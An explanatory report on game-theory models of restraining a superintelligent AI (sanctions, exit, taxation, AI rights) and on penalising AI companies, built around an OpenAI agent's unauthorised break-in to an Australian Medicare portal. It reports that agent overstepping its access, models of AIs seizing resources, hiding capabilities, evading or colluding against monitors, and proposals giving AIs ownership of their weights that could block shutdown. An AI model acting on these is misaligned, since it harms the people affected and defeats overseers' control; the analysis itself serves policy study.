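Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, imagines an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It needs zinc, which people own, and can buy or steal it. If it steals the zinc, people can accept the theft or sanction the AI at some loss to themselves. A sanction means taking back the zinc and imposing a further penalty, such as a fine, a limit on electricity or the loss of internet access.

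Suppose the AI gains 1 unit by buying the zinc and 10 by stealing it, but has a net loss of 5 if it steals and people sanction it. People lose 10 units if they leave the theft unpunished. If they would lose only 6 in total by sanctioning the AI, they will do so, and the AI, foreseeing this, buys the zinc. If they would lose 14, they are better off accepting the theft, so the AI steals. The threat of a sanction is credible only if people lose less by carrying it out than by accepting the theft.

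Thompson's people get the zinc back by punishing, while a selfish player in the last round of the public goods game gets nothing. If the people could only hurt the AI and not recover what it took, they would lose 16 units by sanctioning and 10 by doing nothing, so the threat would fail.

Thompson points out that people may sensibly tolerate small harms, as societies tolerate some crime because perfect enforcement would cost too much. An AI could exploit this tolerance. If a sanction costs people 6 units to impose, the AI could steal 5 at a time, and people who judged each theft separately would never respond. They would have to weigh the cost of the sanction against the later thefts it could prevent.

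The game also assumes that every sanction succeeds. With the numbers above, an AI that sometimes escaped would buy the zinc only if people caught and sanctioned it more than 60 per cent of the time.

### Leaving for a rival

An AI stronger than any government could evade or undo a sanction, so people in Thompson's second game never try one. They can instead move some of their zinc production to an area that a different, equally strong AI controls. The local AI now has a third option, which Thompson calls skimming, where it takes part of what people produce but leaves them enough that they stay.

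The game repeats indefinitely, so the AI's choice depends on its patience. Economists measure patience by how much an agent values income in the next round compared with the same income now. At 0.5, for example, ten units next round are worth five today. Let S be what the AI gets in the round when it takes everything, s what it gets in each later round after people have moved production away, and T what it gets in every round by skimming. The AI skims if:

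patience ≥ (S − T) / (S − s)

With S = 10, T = 6 and s = 2, the threshold is 4/8, or 0.5. If the AI takes everything, it gains 4 extra units now and loses 4 in each later round.

| Patience | Total value of taking everything | Total value of skimming |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 28 | 60 |

A patient AI leaves people something, but not necessarily much. If it could take 9 units without driving anyone away, it would, and the threshold would fall to 0.125. People stay only if they would lose more elsewhere, so exit protects them only if some rival takes less. Thompson suggests that a rival might need less zinc or be more benevolent. If the AIs collude, or one of them dominates, people have nowhere better to go. Exit also protects only what people can take with them, so miners who leave still lose the zinc in the ground.

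### Taxing people to keep them productive

Thompson next removes the rivals, drawing on the economist Mancur Olson's argument that a ruler with a monopoly on theft gains from his subjects' prosperity because they produce more for him to take. People who have lost everything have little reason to produce a surplus again. A patient AI would therefore tax people 6 units every round instead of taking 10 once and 2 in each later round. The threshold is the same as before, although people now have no choices to make.

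Thompson expects such an AI to be patient, since it has no natural lifespan and can keep backups of itself. Some safety researchers favour short-sighted AIs because these seem less likely to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that short-sighted AIs could do more damage than patient ones if they became strong enough to steal.

However, even a long-lived AI may discount the future heavily, because it expects a rival to overtake it or expects to manage without people soon. Suppose it values a payoff in the next round at 0.99 of the same payoff now, but puts only a 50% chance on people's output still mattering by then. Its effective patience is 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495, just below the threshold, so it takes everything now.

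The argument also requires that the AI that takes from people bear the later losses. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes how the Portuguese Inquisition targeted wealthy merchants of Jewish descent, seized their assets and used the money to find more victims. The Inquisition kept what it seized, but the whole country suffered as foreign merchants became reluctant to trade with Portugal. The king and nobility could do little to stop it. Several AIs taking from the same people could have similarly weak reasons to hold back.

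Even when the argument works, people can expect very little from the AI. Thompson applies it to slavery, where a patient AI would provide food, health care and education if these raised the output of the people it owned. He adds that an AI might commit to a fixed tax rate to encourage people to invest. But nobody could enforce that commitment, so the AI would keep it only as long as it benefited from doing so.

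### Payment in advance

In Thompson's last game, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it gains no future taxes by holding back. People move first. If they produce a surplus, the AI steals it. If they produce only what they need to live on, there is little to steal, and the AI must choose between ignoring them and paying in advance for zinc they will produce later. Thompson adapts this game from Peter Leeson's research on trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

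The AI pays for zinc if its patience is at least I/E, where E is the value to it of the zinc it buys and I is what it gains by ignoring people and working on something else. If E is 8 and I is 6, the AI must value zinc delivered later at 75 per cent or more of the value of zinc delivered today. Once paid, people deliver the zinc, because the AI is strong enough to take what little they have if they don't.

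Withholding production has an advantage over punishment. People are tempted to leave punishment to others, but each person has her own reason to withhold production, because any surplus she produces while others hold back will only be stolen.

The game leaves out two things a very strong AI could do. It could take back its payment after people had delivered the zinc, so people would be safer being paid in something they can use up at once, such as medical treatment. It could also threaten to hurt people who refused to work, and such threats worked increasingly well in the extortion experiment by Bolle, Breitmoser and Schlächter.

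Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only when people cannot impose credible sanctions, cannot leave, and face an impatient AI.

### As well off as before AI

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, uses a more demanding standard. The question is whether people would be at least as well off as they were before AI existed. In this model, people and AI divide a fixed stock of resources, such as land and energy. The outcome depends largely on three quantities:

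- **Independence** is the fraction of its productivity that the AI would keep without people's help.
- **Imposable cost** is the output the AI would lose to conflict if bargaining failed, as a fraction of what it could produce with all the resources.
- **Needed share** is the share of the resources that would leave people as well off as before AI.

An AI that does not care about people gives up resources only to avoid losing more. People can therefore do better than before AI only if:

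needed share < (1 − independence) + imposable cost

Suppose people need 20 per cent of the resources, and that this is also enough to keep them working. An AI that would keep 70 per cent of its productivity without them would give up as much as 30 per cent of the resources for their help, so a deal that meets their needs is possible. An AI that would keep 90 per cent would give up at most 10 per cent for their help, so people could get the 20 per cent they need only if they could also destroy more than 10 per cent of its potential output.

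If the AI needs nothing from people, they can restrain it only by threatening damage, and the damage they can do must exceed the share of output they need. In the following example, people can destroy 4 units of output no matter how capable the AI becomes.

| AI's output with all the resources | Output it forgoes by leaving people 20% | Imposable cost | Will it leave them more than 20%? |
|---|---|---|---|
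| 10 | 2 | 0.4 | It may |
| 20 | 4 | 0.2 | No |
| 40 | 8 | 0.1 | No |

To deter an offence, the damage has to outweigh the gain from it, just as a free rider's fine does. That gain grows with the AI's output, so a threat that would protect people at an output of 10 fails at 40.

In this model, a deal that would benefit both sides may exist without being the one people get. A strong bargainer can push people towards what they would have if talks failed, which may be less than they had before AI. Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of assumptions, leaving out the threat of damage. A division that benefited both sides existed in 62 per cent of them, but people ended up better off than before AI, without the AI caring about them, in only 37 per cent. These figures depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities.

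A peace that depends only on the threat of damage is also precarious, because the AI would be better off without people and has a strong reason to disarm them. Mohseni assumes that the damage follows automatically when talks fail. Thompson's first game shows why it might not, since people would inflict the damage only if doing so harmed them less than giving in. To protect people, a sanction must therefore be large compared with the AI's gain and bearable for those who impose it.

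### Which AIs spread

A second result treats AI as a population of variants that developers copy, modify and retire. An aligned variant leaves a share of its resources to people, and a misaligned one tries to keep everything. Mohseni assumes that variants multiply in proportion to what they keep, so generosity puts aligned variants at a disadvantage unless something takes resources from the others. Misaligned variants spread if:

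chance of detection × fraction of resources removed < share that aligned variants leave to people

Suppose aligned variants keep 80 per cent of their resources and leave 20 per cent to people, while misaligned variants keep everything unless caught. If monitors catch a misaligned variant 30 per cent of the time and remove half of its resources, it keeps 85 per cent on average and spreads. If they catch it half the time, it keeps 75 per cent and dies out. At 40 per cent, the two kinds do equally well.

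Detection becomes harder to sustain if the monitors come from the same population of AIs, because Mohseni assumes that misaligned variants do not report one another. The more of them there are, the fewer working monitors remain. This creates a tipping point, a proportion of misaligned variants below which they die out and above which they take over:

tipping point = 1 − share left to people / (detection with all monitors aligned × fraction removed)

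| Chance of detection with all monitors aligned | Resources removed | Tipping point, if aligned variants leave people 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | All | 75% misaligned |
| 80% | Half | 50% misaligned |
| 50% | Half | 20% misaligned |
| 40% | Half | None, because any misaligned variant spreads |

In the third row, under the same rules and penalties, a population recovers when 15 per cent of it is misaligned but not when 25 per cent is. Mohseni recommends monitors from outside the population. But the assumption about monitors may be too pessimistic, because misaligned AIs might punish one another as hypocritically as the immune players in Lausanne did.

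These sanctions can work without deterring anyone, because they remove resources or retire variants. They could therefore reduce the number of agents like Anchor, which kept offending after each penalty. But they require detection, which may become harder as AIs become more capable. In another part of the model, people would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, so aligned and misaligned AIs both hide their abilities, as long as hiding does little harm to their own goals and highly capable AIs are not too common.

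The result deserves more weight if keeping more resources helps an AI to multiply. At present, developers mostly decide which models to copy, and they favour models that people find useful. Mohseni accepts that this is closer to breeding domestic animals than to natural selection. The result would apply more directly to agents that could earn money and pay for their own copies.

### Does the AI still want what people make?

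Thompson's substitutes for sanctions all assume that the AI wants something people will produce in the future. It skims or taxes instead of taking everything, so that people stay and keep working, and it pays for zinc in advance because they have not produced it yet. Mohseni asks what happens when the AI no longer needs what people produce.

In the tax example, the AI earned only 2 units per round after taking everything, because people stopped producing. By Thompson's formula, it would earn more if it learned to run the mines itself.

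| What the AI earns per round after taking everything | Patience at which it prefers to tax |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.8 |
| 6 or more | None is enough |

Once the AI can earn as much from the mines as it collects in tax, even the most patient AI takes them.

Competition between AIs does not solve this problem. Mohseni shows that rival AIs bidding for people's help would offer at most the value of that help. If an AI would keep 95 per cent of its productivity without people, no rival would offer people more than 5 per cent of the resources.

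Thompson considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop. But this would work only if the AI wanted something people could offer, and a self-sufficient AI may not.

Thompson also treats humanity as a single player. In Mohseni's model, if several groups can supply what the AI needs, it deals with whichever asks for least, and competition leaves each group with no more than it would have without a deal. In one example, 5 per cent of people control the computing the AI depends on. They stay better off than before AI until the AI's independence reaches 0.92, even if it cares nothing for them. Everyone else already needs the AI to care a great deal for them to stay better off when its independence is 0.5. The gap follows from Mohseni's assumptions that everyone else has a weaker bargaining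 position and more to lose in a conflict.

### Will human work stay valuable?

Thompson expects a superintelligence to keep wanting human output because of comparative advantage. Even a worker who is worse at everything can be worth hiring if the employer's time is valuable enough. Salib and Goldstein illustrate this with a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant needs an hour and charges $300. The lawyer hires the accountant because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost earnings.

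An AI can copy itself, so it may never be short of time in this way, but it could be short of chips or energy. If chips are scarce, hiring people makes sense, because people do not need AI chips to live. If energy is scarce, people use up energy the AI needs. Salib and Goldstein accept that an energy-limited AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

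The lawyer hires the accountant partly because she cannot take the accountant's property. Suppose she could, and the property would earn her $250 in the same period. She would lose $500 by doing her own tax return but gain $250, for a net loss of $250. That is less than the accountant's $300 fee, so she would do better to take the property, even though the accountant's work is still worth more to her than the fee.

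Mohseni makes the same point more generally. Comparative advantage means that people add something to the AI's output, but this protects them only if their contribution is worth more to the AI than the resources they need. Horses could still pull carts after tractors and motor vehicles arrived, but the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half.

Human work may never lose its value to AI, and if it does, the timing is uncertain. New kinds of work may keep appearing, and Mohseni assumes, rather than shows, that the AI grows more independent. If people remain hard to replace, Thompson's substitutes could last a long time.

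### Could an AI have enough?

Mohseni also reaches the stronger conclusion that once an AI no longer needs or fears people, they keep their standard of living only if it gives enough weight to their welfare. If the AI's goals are insatiable, so that extra resources become ever more valuable to it as it grows more capable, the weight required approaches 100 per cent.

Mohseni's result depends heavily on whether the value of resources grows with the AI's capability. When it did, 42 per cent of the combinations of assumptions required a weight of at least 90 per cent. When it did not, none did. An AI whose goal was a fixed number of paperclips might stop once it had them, but one whose goal was as many as possible would never stop.

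The simpler result about damage requires only that the AI could always use some of people's share, even if its goals are not insatiable. If it can get everything it wants elsewhere, it may leave people alone, and Mohseni accepts that they would then be no worse off than before AI. An AI that wants their land or energy could harm them without violence by outbidding them.

Economic growth could also help by reducing the share people need. In the version of the model Mohseni uses for calculations, if people become four times as productive with their resources, the share they need falls from 20 per cent to 5. A threat to destroy 4 units would then still be enough at an output of 40, because 4 units is 10 per cent of that output. But people will always need some land, food and energy, however productive they become.

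The damage people can do to an AI might also grow with its capability. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. If it cut the AI's output by a quarter at any level of capability, the loss people could impose would stay at 0.25, above a needed share of 0.2. They expect this to hurt people relatively little, because most ordinary computing uses other hardware. An automatic trigger would also make the threat more credible, since nobody would have to decide to carry it out. However, the AI would have good reason to disable the system first or build its own chip factories, and a false alarm could be extremely damaging.

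### Giving an AI something to lose

Before an AI becomes too strong to sanction, Salib, a legal scholar, and Goldstein, a philosopher, propose changing what it stands to lose. They start from a prisoner's dilemma between humanity and a moderately powerful AI, one that could win or lose a conflict. If neither side attacks, each gets 3,000 units. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Threatening the AI with punishment changes little, because it already expects people to shut it down or reprogram it.

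They would therefore give such AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. People and AIs could then trade, with each side gaining, say, 3 units per exchange. After 1,667 exchanges each would have more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking.

That calculation treats future gains as worth as much as present ones. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would generally just require more exchanges, but it can also make any number insufficient. If the AI values each exchange at 99.9 per cent of the one before, all future exchanges together are worth only 3,000 units. Trade beats an attack only if the AI values each exchange at more than 99.94 per cent of the one before. That condition is easier to meet if exchanges take place every few seconds. Even then, each side has to trust the other not to attack, because attacking remains the best response to an expected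 attack.

Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. In one randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. This is encouraging for cases where both parties gain from each other, but it does not cover those where one party has stopped gaining.

Rights would also make ordinary sanctions possible. An AI with money and contracts could be fined or barred from some kinds of business, as a dishonest lawyer can lose a licence. Salib and Goldstein would use such penalties to stop AIs from improving themselves without human oversight. They would set each penalty by how far the offence helped the AI escape control, even if the offence had not yet harmed anyone. Rights would give AI agents something to lose, which they now seem to lack, but would also give them the reasons Kolt warned about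 to accumulate money and conceal offences.

An AI with rights could use its earnings to become too strong to sanction. Salib and Goldstein reply that a moderately powerful AI without rights would attack anyway, so granting rights could at worst delay the conflict. They concede that the delay might leave people facing a stronger opponent. Their reply also depends on the payoffs they chose, which make attacking the best choice for any AI without rights. If people could reliably retrain or contain the AI, granting it rights could create a new danger.

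Much depends on which rights an AI receives. Salib and Goldstein would not give it rights to privacy, to copy itself or to improve itself. *Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and proposes giving AIs inalienable ownership of their weights, or parameters, and of the computing power they need to exist. That could prevent people from retraining an AI or switching it off. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that giving AIs rights is compatible with being able to switch them off, because the law already balances one party's rights against another's and could allow a shutdown after due process.

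None of these rights would protect people from an AI that could reliably overpower humanity. Salib and Goldstein write of that case, "We are dead either way." Mohseni adds that once people had lost their leverage, only another AI or a constraint inside the AI itself could enforce a law on AIs. People would then depend on how well they had designed that enforcer. So Salib and Goldstein would rather grant rights too soon than too late, and Mohseni wants binding commitments from AIs while people can still halt their development.

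## Punishing the companies that run AI agents

People can still stop today's AI agents, usually through the companies that run them. A dispute in Australia in 2026 tested what a government can do to such a company. An OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. By the start of December OpenAI had apologised and tightened its safeguards, but Australia had not penalised it.

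### The Medicare breach

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. The agent, which lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models, first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare portal's server without an account or password. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, and wrote a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

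| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
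| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public | 97 |

OpenAI sent its email to an inbox meant for security tip-offs from the public. Stone (2026) points out in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* that the company had staff in Australia and a lobbying firm that knew how to reach ministers. OpenAI explained that it wanted to investigate first and give the government a full account, Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*. The government caused some of the delay, since the email took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

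The direct harm was small, and Albanese called it minor. But Services Australia had to investigate and repair its system, with help from other agencies. Stone asked officials what this had cost, and nobody could say. A court would need that figure to make OpenAI pay for the harm.

### What the law allowed

In September Albanese said that an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could be criminally charged, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). Australia already had an offence of unauthorised access to restricted data, but a prosecutor has to prove intention or knowledge. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the lawyer Blaine Hattie says that an agent cannot have criminal intent because it is not a legal person, so the prosecutor must show that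 the company had it. Hattie says this is very hard when the agent did something its operator neither directed nor foresaw.

Even a conviction would have cost OpenAI little. The offence carries up to two years in prison, which Australia's general formula converts into a maximum fine of A$198,000 (about US$138,000) for a company. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that by October OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day on computing to review its agents' past behaviour. The maximum fine would have equalled less than seven hours of that spending.

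In November the Guardian reported that OpenAI would not face criminal penalties, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). It was still unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law. When reporters asked Albanese whether that was why OpenAI had not been charged, he did not answer directly.

The government instead accepted 18 recommendations from an official review and promised legislation in 2027. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the plan would let a new regulator penalise AI companies that breach safety obligations, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) notes that the government had not yet said how large the penalties would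 be.

The review also proposed considering a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if its model did harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. A prosecutor would have to show that the company had not taken those steps, but would no longer have to prove that anyone intended the harm. In the Medicare case, the question would have been whether a reasonable developer lets an agent without the usual safeguards browse the live internet.

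### Punishing a company that confesses

Australia learned of the breach only because OpenAI reported it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that Services Australia might otherwise never have discovered it. A heavy fine could therefore discourage companies from reporting breaches.

Suppose the fine for a breach is $10 million, and a company that hides one has a 10 per cent chance of being found out. If it reports the breach, it pays $10 million. If it hides the breach and the penalty is the same, it expects to pay only $1 million. A company that cared only about fines would report the breach only if:

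fine after reporting < chance of discovery × fine after hiding

In this example, the fine for a hidden breach would have to be more than $100 million. If the government reduced the fine to $1 million for a company that reported promptly, a fine above $10 million for a hidden breach would be enough.

The Australian review recommended that the government consider making reports mandatory within a fixed time. It also suggested protecting those who report, in the same way that existing rules limit how the government can use what companies tell it about cyber attacks. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic told parliament they would welcome mandatory reporting.

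Companies also have reasons beyond the law to report breaches. An employee may leak a hidden breach, which would damage the company's reputation more than reporting it would have. OpenAI reported this breach even though concealing it was unlikely to bring a fine. But the regulator still needs a way to discover hidden breaches, and Stone writes that AI companies currently hold almost all the evidence. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* likewise accepts that developers know most about how their models behave.

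### Eight minutes of revenue

California, New York and the European Union have laws that let them fine the developers of the most advanced models. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. The EU's AI Act covers many more kinds of AI. An amendment in July 2026 postponed its rules for high-risk uses, but the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

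These fines can be compared with Anthropic's revenue, which was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing reported by Fortune. That is about $128,000 a minute.

| Law | Maximum fine | Equivalent in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes of Anthropic's third quarter |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 8 minutes of Anthropic's third quarter |
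| RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | 23 minutes of Anthropic's third quarter |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 11 days of the previous year, for a large company |
| EU AI Act, banned practices | €35 million or 7% of the previous year's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 26 days of the previous year, for a large company |

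The EU's percentage-based fine grows with a company's revenue, but lags by a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion, or $5.6 billion a year at that rate, so a 3 per cent fine would be $168 million. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in that much in 22 hours. A fine based on a year at the newer rate would be about $2 billion. The EU's threat is therefore weakest when a company is growing very fast, which may also be when it is most tempted to rush.

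Comparing fines with revenue can mislead, however, because a fine only has to outweigh what the company gains from the offence. If an incident report costs $200,000 to prepare and the fine for skipping it is $1 million, skipping it loses money on average when the chance of being caught is above 20 per cent. The American fines may be large enough to deter paperwork offences such as this.

California's fines are far too small to deter a company from skipping safety tests to release a model sooner. If a company with Anthropic's revenue could raise it by 5 per cent for a week by skipping a test that its safety framework requires, it would gain about $65 million. Even if California were certain to catch the company, the state would need to prove more than 65 separate violations to fine it that much. The EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent of turnover would be enough at either of the turnovers above,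 if the Commission caught the company often enough and imposed a fine near the maximum.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Before signing it that December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that cut the maximums to $1 million and $3 million.

SB 53 also applies to few incidents. Its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialized, although it includes cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. If an agent broke into a statistics portal and hurt nobody, the incident would probably not count.

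Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, argues that AI companies are so wealthy that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough". That is true of fixed fines, but a wealthy company can also pay a much larger fine, and legislators could raise the low maximums they chose. A company that can't pay for the harm it does is harder to deter with fines than a wealthy one.

### When a firm cannot pay for the harm

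Lawyers call someone "judgment proof" if they have too little money to pay what a court orders. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that such a party takes too little care even when the law holds it responsible for all the harm it causes.

Suppose a firm has a 10 per cent chance each year of causing an accident that does $100 million of damage. For $2 million a year, it could reduce that chance to 5 per cent. The precaution prevents $5 million of expected damage a year, so it is well worth taking. But the firm compares the $2 million with its own expected savings, which are limited because it can never pay more than it owns.

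| What the firm can pay | Expected payments without the precaution | Expected payments with it | Saving | Does the firm spend $2 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million | Yes |
| $50 million | $5 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | Yes |
| $30 million | $3 million | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | No |
| $5 million | $0.5 million | $0.25 million | $0.25 million | No |

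Below $40 million, the firm is better off taking the risk. Raising the damages would not change this, because the firm already stands to lose everything it has.

The threshold falls to $20 million if the firm is liable only when it has been negligent. A firm that takes the precaution then pays nothing after an accident, so it saves its whole expected payment instead of half. The firm with $30 million now takes the precaution, because spending $2 million saves it $3 million. Australia's proposed "failure to prevent" offence has the same advantage, since a company that took reasonable steps would not be guilty. But a court may not know which steps were reasonable for a new kind of AI agent.

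For ordinary harm, this is mainly a problem with small operators. A business with $1 million in the bank can rent a powerful model and give it access to its clients' accounts. If the agent does $10 million of damage, the clients can recover at most a tenth of it. OpenAI could easily pay for a breach like the one in Australia. But a large company can also avoid paying by running risky agents through a subsidiary that owns almost nothing, if the courts don't hold the parent company liable.

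Even the richest companies are judgment proof for catastrophic harm, meaning they could not pay the full damages. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could cause a catastrophe that does $20 trillion of damage, and a precaution would reduce the probability by one in a thousand. The precaution is worth $20 billion to society but at most $1 billion to the company's owners. If it costs $2 billion, they have no financial reason to pay for it. Liability also works only if courts and claimants survive, and they might not survive the worst catastrophes.

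Governments can deal with small operators by requiring them to carry insurance. An insurer that has to pay for the harm an agent does has a reason to check what the agent can do and to charge careless operators more, but no insurer could cover $20 trillion in damage.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages in smaller cases where the company could easily have caused a catastrophe, so that it pays for the risk while it can still afford to. In the example above, $19 trillion of damage would go unpaid. If a company had about 1,000 such near misses for every catastrophe, courts would have to add $19 billion in punitive damages to each case. Nobody knows the true ratio, so judges would have to guess it. They would also have to distinguish real near misses from accidents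 that could never have become much worse, and the Medicare breach could be either.

A government could instead forbid the dangerous activity in advance, or punish the people who decide on it. Walsh wants the officers of AI companies to be criminally liable. The threat of prison does not depend on a company's assets. But it still requires a working court, and it gives managers more reason to hide what went wrong.

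### The campaign against Alex Bores

A company can also respond to a sanction by punishing whoever imposed it, as some players did in the laboratory. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, sponsored the RAISE Act and then ran for Congress in Manhattan. In November 2025 a political committee called Leading the Future named him as its first target.

The committee had started that August with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, a large investor in AI companies, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The committee said it was prepared to spend $10 million against Bores, and an affiliated committee had spent more than $1 million by the end of February 2026.

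The committee said it opposed him because a patchwork of state laws would slow American AI companies and help China overtake them, and because Congress should set a single national standard. Many people who have no stake in an AI company share that view. On this account, the campaign was meant to keep him from writing more laws like the RAISE Act in Congress, not to take revenge for it.

The advertisements mostly attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company whose software the US immigration authorities use. Bores says he left over the company's work for those authorities. Joe Lonsdale, one of the committee's donors, co-founded Palantir. A wealthy opponent can campaign on whichever issue will hurt the candidate most, so it does not have to win the argument about AI.

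Several well-known candidates stood in the Democratic primary in June 2026, so the result does not show how much difference the advertisements made. Their effect on other legislators may matter more. A state assembly member who is thinking of sponsoring an AI law now has to consider the risk of a $10 million campaign against her. That is less than a tenth of what the committee started with, so it could afford to threaten several legislators at once. Laws that legislators decided not to propose are hard to count, as are people who were afraid to punish free riders.

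Bores had some protection because the AI industry was divided. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation and whose affiliate spent $450,000 to help him. Legislators who rely on such help may find it harder to sanction the company that funds it. The campaign against Bores also made him better known, and he used it to raise money.

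### Customers and staff

Customers can punish a company without waiting for a law. In one of the largest attempts so far, a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their OpenAI subscriptions after the company agreed, on 27 February 2026, to supply its models for classified work at the US Department of Defense. Anthropic had just lost its own work there after refusing to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and critics accused OpenAI of taking advantage.

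The market researcher Sensor Tower measured the response in the United States. TechCrunch reported its figures:

- On 28 February, people removed the ChatGPT app from their phones almost four times as often as the day before, a rise of 295 per cent. The typical daily change over the previous month had been 9 per cent.
- Downloads of ChatGPT fell by 13 per cent that day.
- Downloads of Anthropic's Claude rose by 51 per cent.

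On 2 March OpenAI announced changes to the contract, including a statement that nobody should intentionally use its system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the original deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". But OpenAI kept the contract, and critics thought the word "intentionally" made the restriction too weak.

Hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Google had also signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's limits, and the press was hostile, so the boycott was not the only pressure on OpenAI. Sensor Tower's figures cover only a few days, measure changes from a base it did not publish, and do not show how many paying customers stayed away. Still, customers, staff and reporters got OpenAI to change a contract within three days, while the Australian government does not plan to introduce its AI legislation until 2027. Customers could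 leave easily because Claude was an adequate substitute and switching cost almost nothing. A hospital or government department that had built its work around one company's models could not have switched over a weekend.

Staff have a different kind of power, because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers and engineers. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on robotics hardware, resigned over the military contract. But protest is riskier for employees who are easier to replace. At Microsoft, a group of workers campaigned for more than a year against the company's sales to the Israeli military, and Microsoft fired several of them in 2025 after protests that included a sit-in at the office of its president, Brad Smith. That September, the company stopped providing some cloud storage and AI services to an Israeli intelligence unit. Smith credited a Guardian investigation,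 which had reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers.

Employees do not always side with those who want to restrain their company. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within five days. Many of them held shares whose value depended on the company's success. The board had the legal power to remove Altman but could not keep him out when nearly the whole staff objected.

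### What an operator can lose

Companies are still much easier to punish than the agents they run. An agent may be indifferent to a fine, but a company has shareholders who want the money and managers who want to keep their jobs. Authorities can also find a company and question its representatives. Kwon flew from the United States to Sydney to answer the committee's questions, and told it that OpenAI's response "was not good enough".

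Outside pressure can also lead a company to change how its agents behave. OpenAI cut off live internet access in the research environments where the trouble had started and gave its agents stored copies of web pages instead. It said its new monitoring would have detected the activity in Australia and alerted staff at once. Kwon said the share of the company's computing power used to make its models behave as intended had risen to a low double-digit percentage.

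Australia's anger did not cause most of this. OpenAI had begun reviewing its agents and tightening its safeguards after the agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in July, two months before Albanese made the Medicare breach public. Australian pressure more plausibly explains the apology, Kwon's appearance and OpenAI's promise to warn victims sooner, even before it has all the facts. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) presents these commitments as a way to rebuild trust with Australians, which suggests that the company had something to lose there.

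Governments can threaten to restrict a company's operations as well as fine it. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a general-purpose model from the EU market. Australia can refuse permission for data centres, and The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that the breach led to closer scrutiny of such approvals. The official review recommended encouraging AI companies to do research and training in Australia, expressly to increase the government's leverage over them. A company with laboratories and data centres in a country has more to lose there than one that only sells subscriptions, but the country also has more to lose if the company leaves, so its government may become more reluctant to punish the company.

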